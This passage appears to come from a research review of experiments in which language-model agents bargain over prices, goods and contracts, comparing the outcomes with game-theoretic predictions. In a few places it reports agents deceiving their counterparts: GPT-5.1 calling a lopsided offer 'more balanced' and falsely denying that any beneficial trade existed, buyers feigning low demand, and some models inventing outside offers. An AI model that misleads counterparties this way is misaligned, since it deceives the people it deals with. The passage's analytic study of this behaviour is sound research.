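Other models changed more. Erdogan and colleagues score each agreement by four times the product of the two shares, which gives 1 for an equal split and 0 if one side takes everything. Between two and six messages, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.06 to 0.83 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 0.24 to 0.92. If all of GPT-6 Sol's agreements at each message count had split the surplus identically, the starter's share would have fallen from 98% to 71%. Grok 4.7, from xAI, was an exception, as its sellers still took 98.7% at six messages when they started and 17.4% when they did not.

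The same models took almost everything when only one offer was possible, so a general preference for equal division cannot explain this pattern. A self-interested starter with six messages could refuse every counteroffer and make the same extreme demand at the end. Most of the models instead moved towards an equal split as they exchanged offers, much as GPT-4 did.

GPT-5.1 sometimes did hold out. With six messages and full information, the starter made an offer on the fifth message, its last, in 17 of 30 negotiations (56.7%), and 13 of those 17 offers (76.5%) demanded a larger share than its previous one. When the agents knew only that a profitable price existed, the starter made an offer on the fifth message in 5 of 30 negotiations (16.7%), and 2 of those 5 offers (40%) demanded a larger share. Five offers are too few to show that information changed how the starters used their last offer,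 though it clearly changed how often they reached it.

### A three-stage game against people

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) ran the three-stage game with discount factors of 0.6 and 0.4 at the University of Osaka. Of their 78 participants, 26 played against one another and 52 played against GPT-5.4. Each participant played ten rounds for real money. The prompt gave GPT-5.4 the rules and the history of the current round, but no advice on strategy.

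As Player 1, GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 games. It made the equilibrium offer of 16 once. It may have overlooked its own last offer in stage 3. If the game ended after stage 2, Player 2 could take all 100 points there. Those points would be worth 40 to Player 2 in stage 1, so 40 would be the correct opening offer. But 40 is also roughly what people offer in ultimatum games, and GPT-5.4 may have copied that custom. The offers fit both explanations because Fu and colleagues used only one pair of discount factors. If Player 2's factor were 0.2, a model that ignored stage 3 would offer 20, while a model that followed custom would presumably stay near 40.

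As Player 2, GPT-5.4 rejected 41 of the 260 opening offers that people made. Its counteroffers gave Player 1 an average of 58 to 59 points, far more than people gave in the same position. Fu and colleagues describe these counteroffers as generous, but they are very close to the 60 points that a self-interested player would offer in stage 2, because Player 1 can get the equivalent of 60 by waiting. GPT-5.4's mistake was to reject the opening offers. Keeping 42 points in stage 2 is worth less than getting 17 in stage 1, and in 40 of the 41 cases it had turned down more than its own counteroffer could bring it. It seems to have judged each stage sensibly on its own without connecting the two.

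People did not follow the theory either. Their opening offers averaged 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI, and almost nobody offered 16 or less. Human players in the stronger position took 57.5% of the total payoff against other people and 62.4% against GPT-5.4, compared with 84% in equilibrium. Their opening offers fell by about a point per round, so they may have been learning how strong their position was. GPT-5.4 could not learn this way because it had no memory between rounds.

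Participants also responded to whether anyone could benefit from the AI's earnings, a factor the theory leaves out. They accepted 97.6% of the AI's opening offers below half in the version of the game where its earnings could go to another participant, compared with 86.0% when its points were worth nothing to anyone.

### Whether patience pays

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, varied patience directly. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). They alternate offers on quantity and total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

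The main experiment covers every combination of two levels of demand, two possible first proposers and four pairs of discount factors, making 16 conditions. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played copies of themselves 15 times in every condition, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. Each agent's prompt gave both discount factors. Liang and Xu compare the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player follows the best plan given its beliefs about what the other knows and updates those beliefs from the other's offers.

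The shares moved in the predicted direction, but only about two fifths as far as predicted. Buyers took 70.9% of the surplus when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2% when the factors were reversed. In equilibrium they would take about 91% and 13%, a difference of 78 points rather than the observed 31. All nine models gave the weaker side more than the equilibrium does.

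Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on the division and report that it accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But the four factors in the analysis together explain only 15% of the variation, so patience accounts for about 13.5% of the total. The company that made the model is not one of the four factors.

The division varied widely by provider. In self-play, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. With Qwen3-Max, buyers took 91%, so the copy of the model playing the seller gave away nearly all of the surplus to the copy playing the buyer. The rules cannot explain the differences between providers, because all of the models faced the same 16 conditions. Liang and Xu point out that a universal effect of training models to be agreeable does not explain them either, because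 such an effect should push all of the models the same way.

Model capability affected the total surplus more than its division. The strongest model from each company reached 98.9% of the available surplus, before any discount for delay, and the weakest reached 91.0%. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself, so these figures don't measure the advantage of a strong model over a weak one.

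Changing the prompt changed the division for some models. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers and no messages, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5 mini and fell for two of Google's models. The order of the three companies stayed the same, both in this test and when they removed all mention of discounting, which made the negotiations longer. They caution that buyers and sellers had different prompts, written for their roles, so the shares describe the models' behaviour under those prompts and don't establish a built-in bias towards one side.

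Two other predictions, a first-mover advantage and early agreement, were less accurate. Rubinstein's formula, applied to the four pairs of discount factors, gives a buyer about 8 points more on average for proposing first, but the measured difference was 1.3 points. The formula assumes complete information, which the agents did not quite have, but they made little use of the first move in any case. Negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. With the discount for delay included, the agents lost about a third of the available surplus, much of it by waiting.

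Another result suggests that the models react to patience without fully accounting for its value. A company that delegates a negotiation can write any discount factor into the agent's prompt, including a false one. In theory, a buyer whose true factor is 0.9 only weakens its position by announcing a lower one. Yet five of the nine models earned more on average as buyers when the prompt understated their patience. This may be partly because impatient agents settled sooner. As sellers with the same true factor, all nine models did best on average when the prompt gave the true value.

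### What each side knows

A player with the last offer can take the whole surplus only if it knows the worst offer the other player will accept. Suppose a seller whose cost is 40 can make a single offer and knows only that the buyer's value lies between 40 and 100, with every value equally likely. Its best price is 70, which half of the possible buyers accept. The seller's share of the surplus in those sales averages 69%, and the buyers keep the rest because the seller doesn't know their values.

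Erdogan and colleagues tested this situation. They gave each agent no information about the other side, coarse information (only that a profitable price existed) or full information (the other side's exact cost or value). With two messages, sellers played by GPT-5.1 took 68.8% of the surplus under coarse information and 97.3% under full information when they started. The match between 68.8% and the calculated 69% may be partly luck, since the researchers chose the costs and values instead of drawing them at random. The rise of almost 30 points is what the theory predicts.

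Full information also made agreement more likely. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached a deal 70% of the time under coarse information and 93.3% under full information, but its deals became far less equal, with the average balance score falling from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, while its balance score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The overall score, however, counts a failed negotiation as zero, and full information raised it for seven of the ten models at six messages. GPT-6 Sol's overall score, for example, rose from 0.71 to 0.83. These seven models used the information more to find a price that both sides would accept than to take a larger share.

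When only one agent had exact information and the other agent started, the informed agent could still get the smaller share. The right to make the last offer affected the division more than the information advantage did.

In price bargaining, the total gain is fixed. In another game, two agents trade two goods that they value differently. Knowing the other's exact values can help them find a better trade, or help one of them get more from a worse one. For GPT-6 Sol, replacing a ranking of the other agent's values with the exact numbers lowered the total gain from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to profit at the first one's expense, it gained 11.1 points and the first lost 22.5. For Claude Sonnet 5, the exact numbers raised the total from 72.1% to 85.6%.

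The damage was greater in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each name one price. Under full information, sellers asked for prices further above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with all but one. Many profitable trades then failed because the bid was lower than the asking price and the agents had no later round in which to back down. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum.

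Agents also made misleading claims to each other about the value of a deal. In one exchange of goods, GPT-5.1 described its counteroffer as "more balanced", although the offer raised GPT-5.1's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even trade. In another exchange, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed, but Gemini challenged the claim and obtained the best trade possible. These two conversations show that such claims occur and can fail, but not how often.

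In the supply-chain game, only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. A buyer with high demand could pretend it was low to negotiate a smaller payment. Liang and Xu had a language model classify the agents' reasoning, and it found signs of this pretence in 13.8% of high-demand buyers' turns on average, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers. The models therefore had some grasp of what the private information was worth, but they did not adjust to circumstances. Buyers pretended least often when they were impatient, although in equilibrium that is when they have the most reason to do so. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between high and low demand, although they could have made an offer designed to reveal which kind of buyer they faced.

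### Outside options and time pressure

In Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), *LLM Rationalis?*, a seller who will take no less than 225,000 dollars for a house negotiates with a buyer who will pay no more than 235,000. The human data come from an earlier experiment with the same house, in which the median price was 230,000, exactly halfway between the two limits. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated against itself 100 times. Two settled at a median of 225,000, which gives the buyer the entire surplus, while o4-mini settled at 226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at 228,500.

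All four models, when playing the buyer, opened at 225,000, which is the seller's private limit and a number the buyer shouldn't know. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to judge how much room there was to bargain, but the prompts they print for a second set of experiments give the buyer a "target price" of 225,000. If the buyers in the main experiment had the same target, they were following an instruction, and the final prices partly reflect it. Shah and colleagues also define their measure of the opening position in two ways, as the first offer and as the centre of a curve fitted to all the offers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

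In the second set of experiments, Shah and colleagues gave one or both parties a strong or weak position. A strong seller has other interested buyers and is in no hurry, while a weak seller needs to sell during a recession. A strong buyer has several similar houses to choose from, while a weak buyer has no other house to consider and a family waiting to move. The table gives the median price, in thousands of dollars, when one party was strong or weak, the other was neutral, and the prompt included details of the house.

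| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. Prices moved as expected only with GPT-4.1-mini, and only for buyers. Two models settled at the same price in all four cases, and with o4-mini the weak seller got a much higher price than the strong one. Without the details of the house, strong and weak sellers got the same median price with every model.

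The test is not entirely clean, because a reservation price should already reflect a party's outside option, yet it stayed at 225,000 or 235,000 however strong the prompt made the party. A careful negotiator could reasonably conclude that the other houses on the market did not change what it should accept. That does not explain why the models also ignored time pressure, since a party in a hurry loses more from each further round. The models were also small ones from 2024 and 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

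By the paper's classification of negotiating tactics, o4-mini invented an outside offer 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people.

### Which kinds of power the agents used

Across these experiments, agents made the most use of the kinds of bargaining power that required the least foresight. Several recent models took almost the whole surplus when they could make a single offer and knew the other side's limit. With more messages, most of them gave up much of that advantage, even though they still had the last offer. Patience shifted the division in the predicted direction, but by well under half the predicted amount, and proposing first gave almost no advantage where patience was supposed to make it valuable.

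The evidence that agents ignore outside options is weaker than the evidence on deadlines and patience. It comes from the house negotiations and from the benchmark in which only one of twelve open-weight models raised its acceptance threshold to match what it would get by refusing. The supply-chain and Osaka games set the payoff for failure at zero, so they did not test whether a newer model would hold out for more when it had a better outside option.

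## Equal division when the parties value things differently

When two parties bargain only over a price, splitting the surplus equally has one meaning. When they bargain over several items, it could mean halving each item or giving both parties equal gains. If the parties value the items differently, halving each one may leave both with less value than another division would, and an agent that proposes unequal amounts may be offering equal gains.

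### Four standards of equality

Suppose two parties divide 100 tonnes of timber and 100 tonnes of stone, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Party 1 values timber at 2 points a tonne and stone at 1. Party 2 values timber at 1 and stone at 2. If they halve both goods, each gains 150 points. If party 1 takes all the timber and party 2 takes all the stone, each gains 200.

The trade gives the parties equal gains. It is also the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the gains. That product is 40,000, compared with 22,500 for halving. But neither party gets half of either good, and the goods they receive may differ in market value. If timber sells for $1 a tonne and stone for $3, party 1 leaves with goods worth $100 and party 2 with goods worth $300.

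Equal gains and the Nash solution produce the same division here only because the two parties' positions are symmetric. If party 2 valued stone at 4 points a tonne instead of 2, all four standards would produce different divisions.

| Standard | What party 1 receives | Party 1's gain | Party 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of each good | 50 timber, 50 stone | 150 | 250 |
| Equal money | 100 timber, 33 stone | 233 | 267 |
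| Equal gains | 100 timber, 40 stone | 240 | 240 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 100 timber, no stone | 200 | 400 |

Many divisions give each party $200 worth of goods, and many give equal gains. The table shows the Pareto-efficient one in each case. Halving both goods is the only division in the table that is not Pareto-efficient. If party 1 then swapped a tonne of stone for a tonne of timber, it would gain 1 point and party 2 would gain 3.

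The Nash solution gives party 2 twice as many points because it maximises the product of the gains, which depends on their proportional changes. When the gains are 200 and 400 points, moving another tonne of stone to party 1 would raise its gain by 0.5% and lower party 2's by 1%, so the product would fall. Equalising the gains would mean moving 40 tonnes to party 1, which values stone less, and would lower the total from 600 points to 480.

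### How often models split resources equally

An experimenter has to know the best possible division to tell whether an equal split wastes anything. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) introduces a game in which that division can be calculated. Two agents buy from a shared supply of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each has three private projects that turn particular mixtures of resources into points. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both place their orders simultaneously. If their combined orders for any resource exceed the supply, both get nothing for that round.

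Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, against copies of themselves and against each other. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model had solved on its own with full information, so an inability to do the calculations does not by itself explain poor results.

The two agents ordered the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds (15.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12.7% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 10.7% for GPT-5 mini). Equal splitting was therefore uncommon for all three models, even though a match on a single resource was enough to count. Specialisation, in which the agents settle on separate resources or projects, was about twice as common. A language model that labelled the transcripts found it in 25.8% of all rounds and 43.9% of rounds that reached the highest possible total, though its labels for this pattern agreed only moderately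 with human ones.

In 48.8% of the equal splits, the outcome was suboptimal, meaning that the two agents' combined reward was below the maximum. Yao and colleagues call this "perfunctory fairness" and describe it as a shortcut that spares the agents from finding out what each needs. But when their results are averaged over all pairings and levels of conflict, about 48% of all rounds fell short of the maximum, so equal splits did no worse than other rounds. If "suboptimal" excludes rounds in which the orders exceeded the supply, the overall figure is about 32%, and equal splits look worse than average. On either reading, at most a fifth of the suboptimal rounds were equal splits.

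The highest combined reward is also a questionable target for agents whose prompts told them to maximise their own. In one high-conflict scenario, the highest total is 29 points, which requires giving one agent 27 and the other 2. Halving the 10 units of the resource that both need most gives them 9 and 13, but wastes 2 units because the first agent can use only 3 of its 5. If the second agent got one of those spare units, they would get 9 and 18. That division would also count as suboptimal, since it totals only 27. Yet the product of the two agents' gains is 162, compared with 54 for the division that totals 29, and no other division in that scenario has a higher product.

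The agents could have earned the highest total reward and still shared it by taking turns over the four rounds, but they rarely did. In games that kept the same projects throughout, the agent with the higher reward changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time.

In a further 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, Yao and colleagues showed each agent the other's projects before they began to talk. Suboptimal equal splits fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%, which suggests that missing information had caused most of them. The average combined reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, but the share of rounds that reached the maximum did not rise (52.9% before, 50.0% after). The agents more often settled on a mediocre plan early and kept it. After a round that fell short of the maximum without exceeding the supply, they repeated the same orders 46.7% of the time, up from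 23.1%.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Better information may therefore stop agents from splitting things in half without making them good at trading. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents trade when negotiating over a car. One copy of Qwen3-235B sold the car to another, and they bargained over ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, model, interior and warranty. The experimenters drew each side's valuations at random for every negotiation and scored each agent's result from 0, the worst contract it could sign, to 1, its ideal contract.

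In some conditions, one or both agents also received a list of the other's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice to demand something in return for every concession. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
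| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's score rose by 0.069, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The seller's fell by 0.044, less than twice the standard error, so the fall may be chance. Still, the seller showed no sign of the gain that the information should have brought. With DeepSeek-R1 in both roles, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

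The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If each failed negotiation counts as zero, informing the seller lowers the average for Qwen's sellers from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the average for its buyers at about 0.56. DeepSeek-R1's failure rate hardly changed, so its buyers did benefit when the seller was informed.

Part of the buyer's lead in every row comes from the scoring scale. A seller's ideal price was $55,000, but no buyer could pay more than $45,000, so a seller could not come close to a score of 1. A buyer's ideal price was $20,000, only $5,000 below the lowest price a seller could accept, so a buyer could get closer. The changes between rows are therefore better evidence than the scores within any one row.

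The informed agents understood what the other side wanted. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers were right about more than 70% of the preferences they had attributed to the seller in their written reasoning. But the agents failed to use this knowledge to gain something in return for their concessions. Cosentino and colleagues found that when an agent moved its offer towards what it believed the other side wanted, the terms in that offer that mattered most to the agent itself stayed about the same or got worse, on average.

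Sellers conceded more than buyers did. When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a higher price in return. Their average price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer conceded. The prompt told both agents that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers. This may have encouraged concessions in general, but it does not explain why sellers conceded more than buyers.

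In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side mentioned and was only weakly related to how much the buyer or seller cared about price. If the agents had traded according to their priorities, a seller who cared mainly about price would have obtained a high one and conceded on the interior. The experimenters did not set the opening prices, so the pattern is a correlation. It resembles GPT-4's habit of splitting the difference when it haggled over a price.

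In a second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues measured how far the agreements were from two benchmarks, using the same scale of scores. The average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract was 0.084 when neither agent had information and 0.053 when both did. The distance to the Nash bargaining solution was much larger and barely changed, from 0.240 without information to 0.228 with it. The informed agents therefore missed little of the available gains, but divided them very differently from the Nash solution.

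When both agents had to name a concession and a matching demand before every offer, their agreements stayed about as far from the efficient contracts, and the share of informed negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in went back down to $5,000. Each offer was a sensible trade on its own, but the seller's reversed the trade-in increase the buyer had asked for.

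### Similar totals from different trades

A group's total gain can also hide how its members treat each other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with 10 chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other colour. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as four red chips for three blue ones, and either of the others could accept it. They could not send messages. After nine proposals, the people received the increase in the value of their chips in real money.

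Qian and colleagues then replayed the same games with groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024) and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that assigns a probability to each value the other players might have and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself. After every acceptance or rejection, it rules out the values that are inconsistent with that response. The table gives the results for the three-colour game.

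| Group | Surplus obtained (% of the maximum) | Chips given per chip requested, accepted proposals | Proposer's average gain, accepted proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59 | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80 | 0.94 | $3.17 |

People and GPT-4o created nearly the same surplus in different ways. GPT-4o offered many chips for few and kept little of the gain, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. People proposed trades that were more profitable for themselves, and other players rejected them more often. The Bayesian agents asked for the most and were also often rejected, but their completed trades were valuable enough to give them the highest total surplus.

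These differences don't show up in the total because it adds the proposer's gain to the responder's. In a group of three GPT-4o copies, each player makes generous offers on its own turns and receives them on the others' turns, so the concessions largely cancel out. They would not cancel out against a player who accepted generous offers but made none. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so their data do not show how much GPT-4o would have lost to people or to the Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents also had an easy environment, since they assumed that others would accept any profitable swap and played against copies programmed to do so.

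Some of the concessions were probably miscalculations rather than generosity. The prompt told the models never to propose a trade that lost them money, but in the two-colour game Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of 31 cents on each of its accepted proposals.

In all three versions of the game, the median proposal accepted among human players exchanged chips one for one, which Qian and colleagues take as a sign of a fairness norm. But trading equal numbers of chips can produce unequal gains. Suppose a red chip is worth 20 cents to the proposer and 60 to the responder, while a blue chip is worth 90 and 50. If the proposer trades one red chip for one blue, the proposer gains 70 cents and the responder gains 10. Because the values are private, the trade looks even to the responder, who does not know how much the proposer gains. A player might propose a one-for-one trade because it seems fair, is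 easy to calculate or seems likely to be accepted. In the survey after the game, people mentioned profit about twice as often as cooperation.

Two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, proposed one-for-one trades much more often. About 90% of their proposals exchanged one chip for one other chip, with almost no gain for the proposer. Qian and colleagues left them out of the main comparison because the models could not reliably make valid proposals, so the pattern may reflect weak play more than a view about fairness.

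### Dividing things among other people

In all of these games, the models had a stake in the result. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, instead asked models to find the fairest way to divide a few indivisible goods, and sometimes money, among other people. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to human participants in 2007, and repeated each problem 100 times per model. They told the models how much each person valued each good.

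Hosseini and Khanna call an allocation equitable if it minimizes the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person. This adapts the equal-gains standard to indivisible goods. Humans met it in 30.7% of their answers, and the models in 6.5% to 8.5% of theirs. The models did better on envy-freeness, which requires that nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met that standard in 51.1% of its answers, and humans in 43.8% of theirs.

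Equalising the parties' gains can leave one party envying the other. In the timber and stone example, when party 2 values stone at 4, equal gains give party 2 60 tonnes of stone, which it values at 240 points. It would value party 1's 100 tonnes of timber and 40 tonnes of stone at 260, so it envies party 1. Under the Nash solution, the gains are 200 and 400, and neither party envies the other.

The same conflict arises in one of the ten problems, which includes money. Three people can each receive a different good, worth 45 to the first, 40 to the second and 45 to the third, and there are 5 units of money left over. Giving the money to the second person leaves all three with 45, and 55.1% of the human answers did this. But the third person values the first person's good at 50, so they would still envy the first. Removing that envy requires giving the money to the third person, who already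 has more than the second. GPT-4o gave the equal solution in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while the other two models never did.

Two of the models could recognise an equal allocation and preferred it, but seldom constructed one. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a short menu of allocations, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of the five. The models' explanations suggest that they seldom constructed equal allocations because they tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which often avoids envy or produces a high total but rarely equalises the gains. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 almost never chose the equal option even from a menu, so it is more plausible that they tolerate inequality.

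Neither result is strong evidence of how a model would bargain for itself. Someone who divides goods among others, as a judge or a parent might, knows everyone's valuations, has nothing to gain and doesn't need anyone's consent. A bargainer usually has to learn or guess the other side's valuations, may hear false claims about them, and gets nothing if the other side refuses. A model might therefore overlook inequality between strangers but refuse a small share for itself, or choose an equal division from a list of options but give away most of the surplus in a negotiation. When Hosseini and Khanna made the model one of the recipients, its answers became more self-interested in some cases and more self-sacrificing in others. The human participants' answers did not change significantly.

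### When an equal split makes sense

An equal split of every good can be a sensible guess when the parties know little about each other and cannot talk. Suppose the parties in the original timber and stone example must make their claims simultaneously, as in the Nash demand game. If both always claim all of their favourite good, each gets 200 when their favourites differ and nothing when they coincide. Each gets 150 in either case if both always claim half of everything, so halving is the better convention unless the favourites differ more than 75% of the time.

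The models did not use halving in this way, even where it would have helped them most. When Yao and colleagues ran their game without messages, the combined orders exceeded the supply in 78% of rounds in the high-conflict scenarios. This could not have happened if both agents had ordered at most half of each resource.

In the example, each party loses 50 points by dividing everything equally. If they can talk, one honest message about what each prefers would avoid that loss, so an equal split is then a failure to exchange information. Consistent with this, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash made fewer wasteful equal splits when they could see each other's projects. A party can have a reason to stay silent, since revealing what it needs most also shows the other side where to press. But the car negotiations suggest that current agents make poor use of such knowledge, so revealing it to them may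 be less dangerous than theory implies.

If models followed a norm of equality, they would keep to it under full information, even where one side had the power to take more. By this test, the pair that Yao and colleagues examined did not follow a norm of dividing each good equally. The evidence for a norm of equal gains is stronger. In the price negotiations by Erdogan and colleagues, most models moved towards equal gains when given several messages, even with full information. An equal split of a price wastes nothing, so the models could settle on it without having to find a trade.

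The human results suggest that the norm people apply depends on whether they can see each other's valuations. In the money problem, which stated everyone's valuations, over half of the human answers equalised the gains. In the chip game, where valuations were private, people typically exchanged equal numbers of chips. People may fall back on equal amounts when they cannot compare gains, and a model trained on their writing could learn this habit without learning the reason for it.

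## How much a stronger agent takes from a weaker one

A model that makes generous concessions loses surplus to an opponent that doesn't concede in return, but the concessions cancel out when it bargains with a copy of itself. Researchers call an agent exploitable if an opponent can use its habits to gain at its expense, but they apply the word to several different weaknesses.

### What exploitability can mean

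The simplest weakness is accepting poor offers. A responder with a low acceptance threshold accepts 5% of the surplus from any proposer, and some agents accept prices worse than their own reservation price. An opponent can benefit from this just by making a low offer. Experimenters can measure the weakness by presenting a fixed list of offers.

An agent can also do worse against a stronger model than against an equal. Suppose a seller gets 50% of the surplus against a copy of itself but 35% against a better negotiator. The seller never accepts a loss, but it gets less because the buyer opens with a lower price, concedes more slowly or guesses more accurately how low the seller will go. Measuring this difference requires pairing different models (cross-play) and keeping the agent in the same role against both opponents.

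Finally, an agent can give in to false or manipulative messages. A buyer who falsely claims to have a cheaper offer from another shop may get a discount that the same counteroffer alone would not have won. *Used Car Salesbots?* calls the tendency to trust such information credulity, and studies it separately from honesty, which concerns what the agent itself discloses or misrepresents. To isolate the effect of credulity, an experimenter has to compare the same offers with and without the message.

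An agent can have one of these weaknesses without having them all. For example, an agent that ignores every message can't be lied to, but it may still accept 1% of the surplus. A firm reservation price prevents an agent from taking a loss, though the agent may still believe every lie that keeps the price within its limit.

### A tournament over prices

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of what a stronger model gains. Five models from 2025 bargained over consumer goods, each playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller posted a price, the buyer answered, and they alternated for up to ten rounds. Each side knew only its own reservation price. All 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, 400 of which offered a surplus.

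The table covers the 400 items with a surplus and averages over all five opponents. The "overall" columns count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share in deals (%) | Buyer overall (%) | Seller's share in deals (%) | Seller overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 77.0 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 43.4 | 72.6 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 49.6 | 45.7 |
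| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 57.7 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 21.0 | 57.6 | 54.7 |

Sellers did better in nearly every pairing, probably because they named the first price, so agents can be compared fairly only within the same role. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 24.3% of the surplus on average as a buyer, but 11.6% when the seller was o3. DeepSeek-V3 took 51.5% as a seller against a copy of itself and 38.2% against o3.

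As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round on average. With a cost of $100, it would open at $304, then drop to $192 and then to $141. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, which reduced its share of the surplus, yet it also closed the fewest deals, 86.4% compared with 98.0% for o3.

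Every agent's prompt contained advice to open aggressively and concede in shrinking steps. The tournament therefore measures how well each model applied that advice, and the differences between models might be smaller or larger without it.

The 200 items without a surplus tested whether agents accept poor offers, since any deal on them meant a loss for someone. As sellers, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 2.3% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.9%. All of these losses came against o3. Each model negotiated 200 times with each of five opponents, and against o3, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 23 times (11.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash 19 times (9.5%).

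This weakness appeared only under pressure from a strong opponent, so a test with a fixed list of offers could easily have missed it. o3 used both offers and messages, and the experiment doesn't show whether the sellers gave way to its prices, its arguments or both.

### The cost of a weaker agent in consumer markets

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much money a weaker agent costs its user. Nine models negotiated over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. In the main comparison, DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models were the weak ones.

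When DeepSeek-R1 played both roles, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. Weak buyers got 3.0% to 5.1% off when facing DeepSeek-R1, while weak sellers gave it 11.3% to 17.4% off. Measured by average payment, the weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and the weak sellers received 7% to 14% less.

The second figure measures the fall in price, although the paper describes it as a loss of earnings. The percentage loss of profit is larger. If a seller's cost is 80 dollars and the price falls from 100 dollars to 86, its profit falls by 70%, from 20 dollars to 6. The averages cover only the 39 negotiations that all seven pairings completed, so they leave out the deals that weak agents failed to close.

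The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's model did. Switching the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while switching the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer changed it by up to 14.9 points. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, the two roles mattered about equally, with a range of 23 points across buyers and 27 across sellers.

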